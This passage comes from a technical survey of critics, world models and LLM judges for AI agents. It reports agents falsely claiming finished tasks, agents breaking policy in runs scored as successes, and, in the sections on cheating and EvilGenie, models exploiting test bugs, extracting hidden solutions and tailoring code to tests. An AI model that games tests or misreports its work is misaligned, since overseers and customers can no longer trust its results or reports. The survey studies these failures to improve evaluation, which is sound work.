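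Suppose the agent considers nine more actions like B, with independent errors. At least one of the ten will score 0.6 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the wider search makes the agent almost always take an inferior action. Averaging several simulations per action reduces this problem if the errors are random, but not if the model makes the same mistake in every simulation.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured a strong form of this effect. Their world model is not a language model. It predicts, in a compressed numerical form, the images that a simulated four-legged robot will see as it crosses a maze. A planner starts with random movements and adjusts them up to 90 times, each time in the direction that should bring the predicted result closer to an image of the goal. Liu and colleagues stopped the planner at several points and executed its plans from 720 saved states.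 The error here is the squared distance between the result and the current target, in the model's own units:

| Adjustments | Error after executing the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The predicted error kept falling while the gap between executed and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first ten adjustments, the planner was mostly finding movements whose results the world model predicted incorrectly.

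The same world model was still useful for choosing among plans that came from elsewhere. It picked the best of eight plans from the long search 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues then trained a separate generator on recorded movements, and the world model picked the best of eight plans from this generator 22% of the time. Over whole mazes, the robot reached the goal in 45% of runs when it followed a single proposal at each level of its planner, 68% with the long search, and 79% when the world model chose among many proposals. Five small adjustments to each proposal before the choice raised this to 89%.

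WebDreamer is closer to the more successful arrangement, since the actor proposes a few sensible actions and the world model only helps to rank them. The analogy suggests that developers should be wary of letting the actor rewrite an action repeatedly until its simulation gets a good rating. It is unclear how far the analogy holds for language models, because an LLM rewrites text in large jumps and can't follow a gradient as the robot's planner did.

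### How accurate the simulations are

In a 2025 revision of their paper, Gu and colleagues also tested the world models separately from the rest of the agent. They took 44 web tasks with known correct paths and collected 279 wrong actions at 141 points along them. The world model simulated the right action and the wrong ones, and the usual critic rated the results. The table shows how often the right action scored at least as high as one wrong alternative, as all the alternatives at that point, and as all alternatives at every point in the task:

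| World model | One alternative | All at one point | All in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 78.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 80.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.4% | 80.9% | 50.0% |
| Dreamer-7B | 88.5% | 83.0% | 52.3% |

These figures are inflated because a tie counts as correct. A critic that gave every action 0.5 would score 100% in all three columns, and ties are likely when each rating can take only three values. The differences between models are also small. In the last column, one task is worth 2.3 points.

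The table also shows how errors add up. The tasks average only 3.2 tested points, but an agent with an 80.9% chance of ranking the right action first, or joint first, at each point would do so throughout a task only about 51% of the time (0.809^3.2). This is close to the 52.3% that GPT-4o achieved.

This test measures whether simulations put actions in the right order, not whether the predicted pages are accurate. The two can differ, as Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, found for world models that, like the robot's, are not language models. They predicted the outcomes of 300 alternative plans from the same starting point and split the squared prediction error into two parts:

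total error = error shared by all plans + error specific to each plan

For a web agent, a shared error might be a wrong page layout that the model predicts after every click. An error specific to one action or plan might be a prediction that a certain button opens the basket when it actually deletes the item. The shared part was clearly larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part gave better rankings than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so neither kind of error is always more important. But a low average error doesn't guarantee that an agent using the world model will choose well.

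### Critics that learn outcomes from recorded runs

In WebDreamer, GPT-4o bases its predictions on what it learned about websites in training. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) instead trained a critic on mediocre agents' recorded runs of the task itself. For one task, the runs were 2,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 asked a simulated donor to give a charity up to $2, and it raised an average of $0.21 per conversation.

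From each run, Hong and colleagues took a situation, the plan the actor had stated there, and a randomly chosen later situation. They trained a small neural network to estimate how likely the plan was to lead from the first situation to the second. When the finished agent runs, GPT-4 proposes a plan and an LLM describes two good and two bad outcomes. The network estimates how likely each outcome is, and GPT-4 can then revise its plan once.

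In one conversation with a sceptical donor, GPT-4 planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The critic gave an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that they would remain unconvinced. GPT-4 changed the plan and offered financial reports and independent endorsements. Besides persuasion, the tests covered an online shop and Avalon, a game in which players hide their roles:

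| Method | Purchases meeting all conditions | Avalon games won | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| LATS, tree search with 30 simulations | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| Agent Q, trained actor and 30 simulations | 48% | – | – |
| Trained critic, outcomes in words | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |
| Trained critic, only a number for success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Trained critic, choice among five plans, no revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |

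The trained critic did better than LATS on all three tasks, with GPT-4 as the actor in both. The tie with Agent Q is harder to interpret, because Agent Q used Mixtral-7B, a much weaker model. On the shopping task, a decision took 5 seconds with the trained critic and 46 seconds with Agent Q. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so small differences mean little, but the scores in the last two rows are far below those of the full method. A single number for the chance of success was useless here, although it came from the same recorded runs.

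The network needs no external reward, because it only learns which situations followed which plans. The judgment of what counts as good or bad comes from the LLM that writes the outcomes. The critic can't detect an outcome that this LLM leaves out. If the LLM doesn't write "the refund goes to store credit", the network never estimates how likely that is, however often it happened in the recorded runs.

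The critic in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, described in the first section, writes the predicted outcome itself and also learns from the final reward. In an example from τ-bench, a customer asks for "a couple of exchanges" and confirms the first. When the actor is about to enter that exchange in the database, the critic predicts that it will succeed but that the second will then fail, because the shop's rules allow only one such change. The actor instead asks whether the customer wants any other changes.

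Hong and colleagues used revisions of this kind to train the actor, and compared the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method whose critic outputs numbers. They trained on 2,500 retail scenarios and tested on 500 new ones, as well as on 500 airline scenarios that were unlike anything in the training set:

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no extra training | 44% | 32% |
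| Qwen2.5-7B with PPO | 31% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the critic in words | 42% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B with PPO | 52% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B with the critic in words | 56% | 43% |

The gain over PPO is large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. On competition mathematics, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the natural-language critic than with PPO (72.7% against 73.4%). The model answers those problems in a single step, so the critic has no later events to predict.

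In both studies, an actor that revised its action after reading the prediction did better than one that chose among several candidates. When the verbal critic only selected the best of four actions for training, QwQ-32B reached 51% on retail instead of 56%. This fits the earlier point about noisy scores, but a simpler explanation is that revision can remove a flaw that all the candidates share, while choosing among them cannot.

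### Comparing the prediction with what happened

WebDreamer never compares its predictions with the pages that appear. It reads the new page and makes new predictions, so a world model that is wrong about a site can stay wrong for the whole run. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison, but only for tasks it has done before. After a successful run, an LLM turns the record into a small program that lists the actions and what the screen should show before each one. When the task comes up again, the agent replays the program without calling a model. If the screen doesn't match, the program stops and the full agent takes over. On a web benchmark, successful replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again.

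Like the temporal-difference error, a mismatch of this kind measures surprise, not distance from the goal, so every screen can match while the task remains undone. In Li's example, a program for adding a contact filled in the form, pressed "Save" and reported success without creating a contact. The stored checks suggest how this can happen. To confirm that the first name has been entered, the program looks for the last-name field, which is normally there anyway. The final state, "contact saved", specifies nothing to look for on the screen.

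In Li's tests, an agent that ran checks before each action solved an average of 0.67 more of 15 phone tasks than it did without them. With only three paired runs, the difference is too small to rule out chance. Li suggests that unexpected screens were rare in such short tasks, and that the checks affect how a run fails more than whether it fails, because they stop the agent before it clicks on the wrong thing.

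A second check made more difference. Before storing a new program, PreAct resets the environment, runs the program from the start and uses the benchmark's evaluator to check whether the task succeeded. Without this test, faulty programs accumulated and the agent solved fewer tasks on the second run than on the first. On each of three benchmarks of 6 to 15 tasks, the change in tasks solved between the two runs was 1.75 to 2.6 tasks better with the test than without it. But the evaluator's result is an external reward, so the improvement doesn't show what the agent could achieve by comparing screens alone.

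The test also roughly measures how well recent models predict a website's behaviour. On 12 tasks in the administration pages of an online shop, it rejected about 83% of the programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's programs typically failed at the first step, while Claude's typically ran to the end and returned a wrong answer, so the rejection rate also includes errors other than wrongly predicted screens.

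Checking after each action is more reliable than simulation in one respect, because s is a real screen. But it can detect a wrong payment only after the agent makes it. PreAct's test before storage has a similar limitation because it repeats the task, which is safe only if the developer can reset the environment or the repetition does no harm.

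## Judging whether a task is finished: customer-service and app agents

A check at the end of a run comes too late to prevent a wrong payment, but it can stop the agent from telling the customer that the task succeeded when it didn't. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed the task but an external check shows that it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that reports a refund of $686 to the customer's card when the database has no record of one. Unlike a crash or a refusal, a false success doesn't prompt anyone to look again.

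### How often agents claim success wrongly

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, by agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and for admissions or open questions, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A failed run with only a claim counts as a false success, and one with only an admission as an honest failure. A person who labelled 200 of these failed runs agreed with the phrase search on 91.5%.

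| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 |
| Failed runs | 393 | 895 | 442 |
| False successes, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% |
| Honest failures, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% |
| False successes, share of all runs | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

The 45% and 47% are not shares of all runs. Customers would probably care more about the share of completion claims that are false. There were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so if the agent claimed completion in every successful run, 7% of its claims (616 of 8,762) were false. If all 361 ambiguous failures also contained a false claim, the share would be 11%.

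The phrase search doesn't test whether the claim is true. "I have refunded $40" is arguably true of an agent that paid in store credit, but the run would still count as a false success. The rate also depends on how false success is defined. In the retail runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, 96% of failures ended as though complete, about twice Advani's share, because Zhang and colleagues didn't require an explicit claim.

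In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis because the benchmark has just one such domain. Models also differ widely. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the runs that Advani inspected, Qwen's reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

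Runs can be labelled more cleanly in AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as email, payments and music, because the agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database and separate tests check the result. Advani used 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written one or the other, and it had written "success" in 1,425 (76%). The runs came from two of the four agent designs on record, because the other two never write "fail". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all far behind current ones.

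Agents with those two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false, compared with 7% on τ²-bench. Most of this gap arises because the AppWorld agents succeeded less often. They had only 589 real successes to claim, so false claims outnumbered true ones even though the agents correctly reported a quarter of their failures.

### Five judges on τ²-bench

Advani then tested whether a language model can spot a false success by reading the run. Five models each judged about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, and returned a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 1. The table shows each judge's AUROC for telling the two apart:

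| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Agent's words removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
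| Task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No score exceeds 0.65. With about 200 runs, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so most of these scores are compatible with chance and the differences between prompts mean little. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the best judge reached only 0.632 even though the prompt included the benchmark's own task specification, with a list of the expected actions.

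The prompts may have hurt the judges' performance. They all limited the output to the verdict and the confidence, which conflicts with the request to go through the run turn by turn. Gemini's checks of Blocksworld plans lost most of their benefit when the prompt no longer made the model write out each step. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, did no better than the other judges.

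There is also evidence that 0.65 isn't a ceiling for LLM judges on this benchmark. A bare verdict is a score with only two values, and if ties count as half, its AUROC is

(1 + a − f) / 2

where a and f are the critic's acceptance rates for successes and failures, as before. The simple critic from the first section had a = 0.83 and f = 0.39, so its AUROC was 0.72. It judged only retail runs by one model, and some of the failures may have lacked an explicit claim, which would have made them easier to spot.

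### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained simple classifiers on runs with known outcomes. They count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which ones predict a false success. A version built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training data. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Part of this score probably comes from recognising the domain. Telecom supplied 44% of the real successes and only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that only recognised telecom conversations would score 0.71 on the full set of runs. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A business that has already checked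 a few hundred of its own runs could use such a classifier. It would be a critic trained on external reward, an advantage the prompted judges didn't have.

Advani reports a much larger advantage for human review. If each method flags the 10% of runs it finds most suspicious, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. But the two figures come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a test set equals the share of runs flagged, times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes caught. That gives

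classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 = 7%

judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 = 45%

If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can catch only 22% of the false successes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method would save more work.

The AppWorld test has a different flaw. Advani compared runs in which the agent falsely claimed success only with runs in which it admitted failure, so the test doesn't measure how well a critic can separate false claims of success from true ones. The best judge, given the task and the sequence of calls to the apps, scored 0.54. But both kinds of run failed, so even a judge that recognised every failure would score about 0.5. A classifier given the same calls scored 0.95, but it had learned to predict whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail", which a developer can look up.

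### Newer judges

Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested four others on 1,240 airline and retail conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with two error rates of 28% and 25%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini both had an AUROC of 0.62. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of failed conversations but rejected 79% of successful ones, for an AUROC of 0.57.

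These figures aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because Li's failures include honest ones. The agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also old. Still, the newer judges made many mistakes on conversations by these much weaker models.

Li also had three of the judges read code patches that 35 agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, without running them. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the median agent's patches that had failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. On the same tasks, all three judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. On τ-bench, every judge except GPT-6 Sol accepted Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's.

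A developer who measures f once and then upgrades the actor can't assume that f stays the same. Li used the error rates measured on an older agent to correct the judged score of its successor. On SWE-bench, this raised the average error in comparing the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

### Does confident language mislead judges?

Advani attributes the low scores to judges treating a confident closing message as proof of completion. The supporting evidence is that the judges gave honest failures much higher failure scores than false successes, which Advani interprets as judgement opposed to the truth. But it is reasonable to believe an agent that admits failure, and the result doesn't show how the judges would have scored the false successes if the agent had said less.

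Two of Advani's other tests measure more directly how the agent's closing message affects the judges. Removing the message raised the AUROC of four judges by 0.004 to 0.076 and lowered that of DeepSeek-R1. In the second test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident claims and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Confident wording therefore sways some verdicts, but the judges still missed many false successes without the closing message.

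Li tested the same idea with a randomised experiment on code. Each judge saw a patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, and the patch with a message the agent had written about another problem. Across about 820 failed patches, adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But a patch contains the whole result, so the message adds little. In a customer-service conversation, a judge that overlooks a missing database call may have only the agent's message to judge by.

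### Judges of web and computer-use agents

Agents that work through a screen are harder to judge in one respect, because the critic may be given only part of the result. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four web agents and compared 12 LLM judges with the labels. The best judge, GPT-4o given a text version of the final page, accepted 83% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it accepted were failures.

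In Li's reanalysis of the same data, this judge's false acceptance rate was only 5% to 18%, depending on the agent, but the agents failed at least two thirds of the time. The judges were also asked about side effects, such as purchases the user hadn't requested. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Later work gives the critic more evidence. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared an LLM judge with hand-written checks that read the application's state directly, on 120 tasks that people had also judged. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the LLM judge matched it on 95. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, but a task usually has several items, so small error rates can add up to many wrong verdicts. The judge's main difficulty was missing evidence. In a terminal, for example, it had only the lines on the screen, and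 the proof of success might have scrolled out of view.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a critic that inspects the application, writes its own checks and can leave a run undecided. On phone tasks it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a vision model acting as judge. On desktop tasks the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. The critic left 18% of phone runs and 22% of desktop runs undecided, and counting these as failures accounts for part of the improvement. It still recognised nearly as many successes as the vision model on desktop tasks (71% compared with 75%) and more on phone tasks.

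Using a stronger model seems to help less than designing a better verifier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures agreement with people by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of runs, a purpose-built verifier reached 0.64 and 0.58, while WebJudge, an earlier design, reached 0.44 and 0.26. Upgrading WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 improved it only modestly.

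A judge may also do better when it can compare the agent's run with a good example. In *Back to Basics* (2026), the judge also had a recording of a person doing the task, and it agreed with programmed checks on 90.5% to 95.9% of runs, depending on the agent. High agreement is easier to reach when an agent nearly always fails, because a judge that rejected every run would also agree with the checks most of the time. The method also requires someone to have done the task before, so it suits benchmarks and routine work better than new requests.

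Long runs are also hard to judge because of their size. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has a judge assess each step of a run, which can mean sending hundreds of screenshots in one request of about 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle such requests.

### Successes that broke the rules

All these error rates assume the external check is correct, but that check can also accept work it should reject. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked at τ-bench runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. The database can still end in the expected state when an agent misstates the refund policy or cancels an order against policy. GPT-5 judged the runs using the shop's or airline's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, checking for six kinds of fault: forbidden actions, false statements about policy, invented data, claims about actions the agent never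 took, ignored wishes and unanswered questions.

| | Retail, all successes | Retail, no violation | Airline, all successes | Airline, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, and the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in retail reversed. The violations aren't equally serious. Forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations on airline tasks, and nearly half of Kimi's were false statements about policy. A single misstatement disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does, so the table probably overstates the share of work a business would have to reject.

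Cao and colleagues examined all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. This check couldn't reveal violations that the judge had missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so self-preference may have made its results look better.

Rules that the benchmark does not check also explain some of GPT-6 Sol's many rejections in Li's study. The τ-bench policies forbid the agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, averaging about seven times in successful retail ones, while GPT-4o broke it much less. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. In retail, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude on the database check but 18 points higher by GPT-6 Sol's verdicts.

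Li's prompt told the critic to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, so the critic was following instructions when it made these rejections. They count as errors only because the goal representation g in the prompt includes rules that the database check leaves out. A developer who wants to know whether the refund arrived and whether the agent followed procedure should check each separately.

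### Tests that reject correct work

External checks also reject some successful runs. In *AgentRewardBench*, the web benchmarks' own rules counted as successful only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. Rules written for one expected result can reject a valid alternative, such as a different listing that also meets the user's request.

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested features it didn't ask for. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some of the original fixes,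 evidently from their training data, so a passing patch doesn't always show that the model solved the problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

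Faulty tests make a good critic look worse than it is. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are correct, but the tests reject 10 of them along with the 40 incorrect ones. A perfect critic accepts 10 of the 50 rejected patches, so its measured false acceptance rate is 20%, although its true rate is zero.

Li estimated how much faulty tests affect the patch judges' measured error rates. GPT-5.5 reviewed 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. It saw the project's own fix and the tests, but not whether the patch had passed, and it considered 41 of the patches (23%) correct. It also reviewed 175 patches that had passed the tests but that most judges had rejected, and found fault with 86 (49%). Adjusting for such disputes lowered GPT-6 Sol's average false acceptance rate only from 36.7% to 34.3%, so faulty tests explain little of that rate. However, GPT-5.5 may make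 the same mistakes as the judges, and Li hasn't yet had people review the patches.

### Cheating as a false acceptance

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that it couldn't produce a reliable score on its usual measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions.

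R&D World reports how much the result depends on the treatment of these runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving the runs out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The usual rule relies on METR detecting the cheating. Any cheating that METR missed counts as a success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

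## What the critic can see: an agent editing a sign-up page

A critic can be wrong because it reasons badly or because it lacks the evidence. These causes are hard to separate when the better critic also sees more, for example by inspecting the application directly. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) kept the agent and task the same and changed only the evaluator that accepts or rejects the agent's work. They conclude that when success is visible only in the outside world, a stronger judge is not enough and the evaluator needs access to that world.

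The idea came from a real website where an agent worked for six weeks and judged its own progress. It approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The controlled version is small, with one agent model, one judge model and three runs per evaluator. The paper is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers.

### Three evaluators for one agent

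The agent's goal is to get more visitors to sign up. It can change the landing page, the marketing text and the steps a visitor has to complete. A program simulates the visitors. It calculates the probability that a visitor signs up from four properties of the page: whether there is a clear sign-up button, how large the page is, how many steps sign-up takes and how long the text is. It then counts the sign-ups in a fixed group of visitors. The group's random numbers stay the same throughout a run, so the count changes only if the page does.

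The agent can't reach this simulator, which runs on a separate network. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't retrieve a secret text stored on the simulator's side.

In each cycle the agent proposes an edit, which goes live if the evaluator accepts it. Otherwise, the system undoes the edit and gives the agent the reason. One evaluator accepts any edit the agent claims is an improvement. Another is a stronger model that reads all the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up count. Its instructions are to require evidence and reject by default, and they include a warning that decorative additions can put visitors off. The last evaluator accepts an edit only if the simulator's sign-up count goes up.

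Each evaluator judged 18 edits, six in each of three runs. The runs began at an average of 33.3 sign-ups, and the numbers of edits below follow from the percentages in the paper:

| | Agent's own claim | Stronger model | Simulator's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits without a gain that it accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Useful edits that it accepted | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Share of accepted edits without a gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
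| Sign-ups at the best point, average | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Sign-ups at the end, average | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the count stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Because the claim was always the same, it carried no information about which edits worked. The stronger model did better, with a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 37.5%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61. But 18 edits are too few to show whether it judged edits better than chance. If the edits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its false acceptance rate would be about 17% to 69%.

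The simulator's count has zero errors by definition, because an error here means accepting an edit that doesn't raise the count, and this evaluator accepts only edits that do. For the same reason, its runs always end at their best point. Counting real sign-ups would produce errors, because real visitors vary. Suppose a page gets 100 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors, and an edit lowers the true figure to 94. If a different 1,000 visitors see each version, the worse page will get more sign-ups about 31% of the time.

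The average of 113.0 comes from three runs that ended at 130, 117 and 92, so the ranking of the evaluators could change with more runs. Park and Choi also tested whether this evaluator helped by giving the agent the numbers. When it reported only "accepted" or "rejected", the average was still 110.0, so most of its benefit probably came from blocking harmful edits.

Park and Choi originally defined an error as accepting an edit that leaves the count unchanged, and they later added edits that lower it. The new definition makes more sense, since harm is worse than no effect. But under the original definition, all three evaluators make zero errors, because every bad edit accepted on the agent's claim or by the stronger model lowered the count. Park and Choi disclose the change and report results under both definitions. They also hadn't formally fixed their plan before the experiment, so its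 results are exploratory.

### Three steps forward, three back

One run with the agent's own claim as evaluator shows how the losses arise:

| Edit | Change | Sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting page | – | 33 |
| Remove two early steps | +14 | 47 |
| Write a new headline and add a clear sign-up button | +48 | 95 |
| Remove a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| Add social proof above the button | −6 | 98 |
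| Add an email field to the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| Add a named testimonial | −6 | 91 |

The first edits fixed obvious faults, so an evaluator that accepted any plausible edit was right to accept them. Once those faults were gone, the agent made edits based on standard marketing advice. These were just as plausible but reduced sign-ups, yet the agent recorded six improvements in a row.

The stronger model made similar mistakes. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits, judging it a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the larger page got 23 fewer sign-ups. It also accepted a short piece of social proof that reduced sign-ups by 10.

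The judge's false rejections are more debatable. In one, the agent had removed email verification, which raised the count by 7. The judge rejected this on the grounds that it would only add unverified sign-ups, and many website owners would agree. It also rejected two edits, which raised the count by 15 and 16, because links might be broken. The simulator doesn't test whether links work, so its count can't show that the judge was wrong. The count is only a stand-in for what the owner wants, and an evaluator that relies on the count will approve any change that raises it.

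### What the judge was missing

The judge could have worked out all four of the simulator's inputs from the files, so its perceived situation (s in the first section) was nearly complete. It lacked the rule that connects the page to the number of sign-ups, and showing it more of the page wouldn't have helped.

Park and Choi also invented that rule. If they had let social proof attract visitors, the judge would have made fewer false acceptances. They acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on such choices. But they argue that the general pattern is realistic, because many ideas that experts find plausible fail when companies test them on real visitors.

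A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results, give this some support. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash predicted the outcomes of 330 such tests, and its agreement with the actual results was barely above chance (κ = 0.14). For the half of the tests with statistically significant results, even that small advantage was uncertain. Judges that used different models or prompts agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.74 to 0.88), so a panel of 16 votes gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Fifteen human experts also agreed moderately well with each other but predicted the outcomes no better than chance, so using an experienced professional as the judge would not necessarily have helped.

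A specialised model may do much better. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on records of people browsing correctly classified 84.0% of 318 past A/B tests as a win for the old page, a win for the new page or inconclusive. The best general-purpose model classified 61.6% correctly. Going by the paper's figures, the specialised model favoured 118 of the 137 new pages that won (86%) and only 8 of the 181 that didn't (4%).

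Pasula and colleagues work for the company that develops the model, so the result needs independent confirmation. They hid the outcomes from the model while it made its predictions, but the comparison would still be unfair if the model's training data had included any of the tests. If the result holds up, a judge doesn't always need the outcome of the current edit, because it can learn how visitors behave from earlier evidence, as the trained critics in the section on simulation learned from recorded runs.

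### When the requirements are visible

Park and Choi also gave the agent and all three evaluators a task on which they expected the judge to succeed. The page had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The evaluators knew these five requirements and could check them in the files. The judge now accepted every edit that met another requirement and rejected all the others. The agent's own claim was still unreliable, since half of the edits the agent approved made no progress.

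In an earlier version of this test, 17% of the edits the judge accepted had made no progress. Part of its input had been cut off, and the input didn't show what had changed since the last accepted version. After Park and Choi supplied the missing text, along with the changes and the earlier verdicts, the errors disappeared. This is direct evidence that the same judge can improve when given more information, though it again comes from only a few edits.

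The comparison between the two tasks is harder to interpret because they differ in more than whether the requirements are visible. The second task, whose requirements are visible, is also much easier, since a short program could check all five. Useless edits left its score unchanged, whereas they did harm on the first task. A better test would keep the original task and tell the judge how the simulator calculates sign-ups. If the judge then made few errors, the missing rule would explain its earlier failures, but if it still made many, its reasoning would also be at fault.

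### A judge that reads code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a judge can do well from text alone. The benchmark gives coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with most of the tests, so an agent can tailor its program to those tests instead of solving the problem. The judge sees the problem and the final code, but not the tests or the agent's reasoning, and decides whether the program is a genuine attempt.

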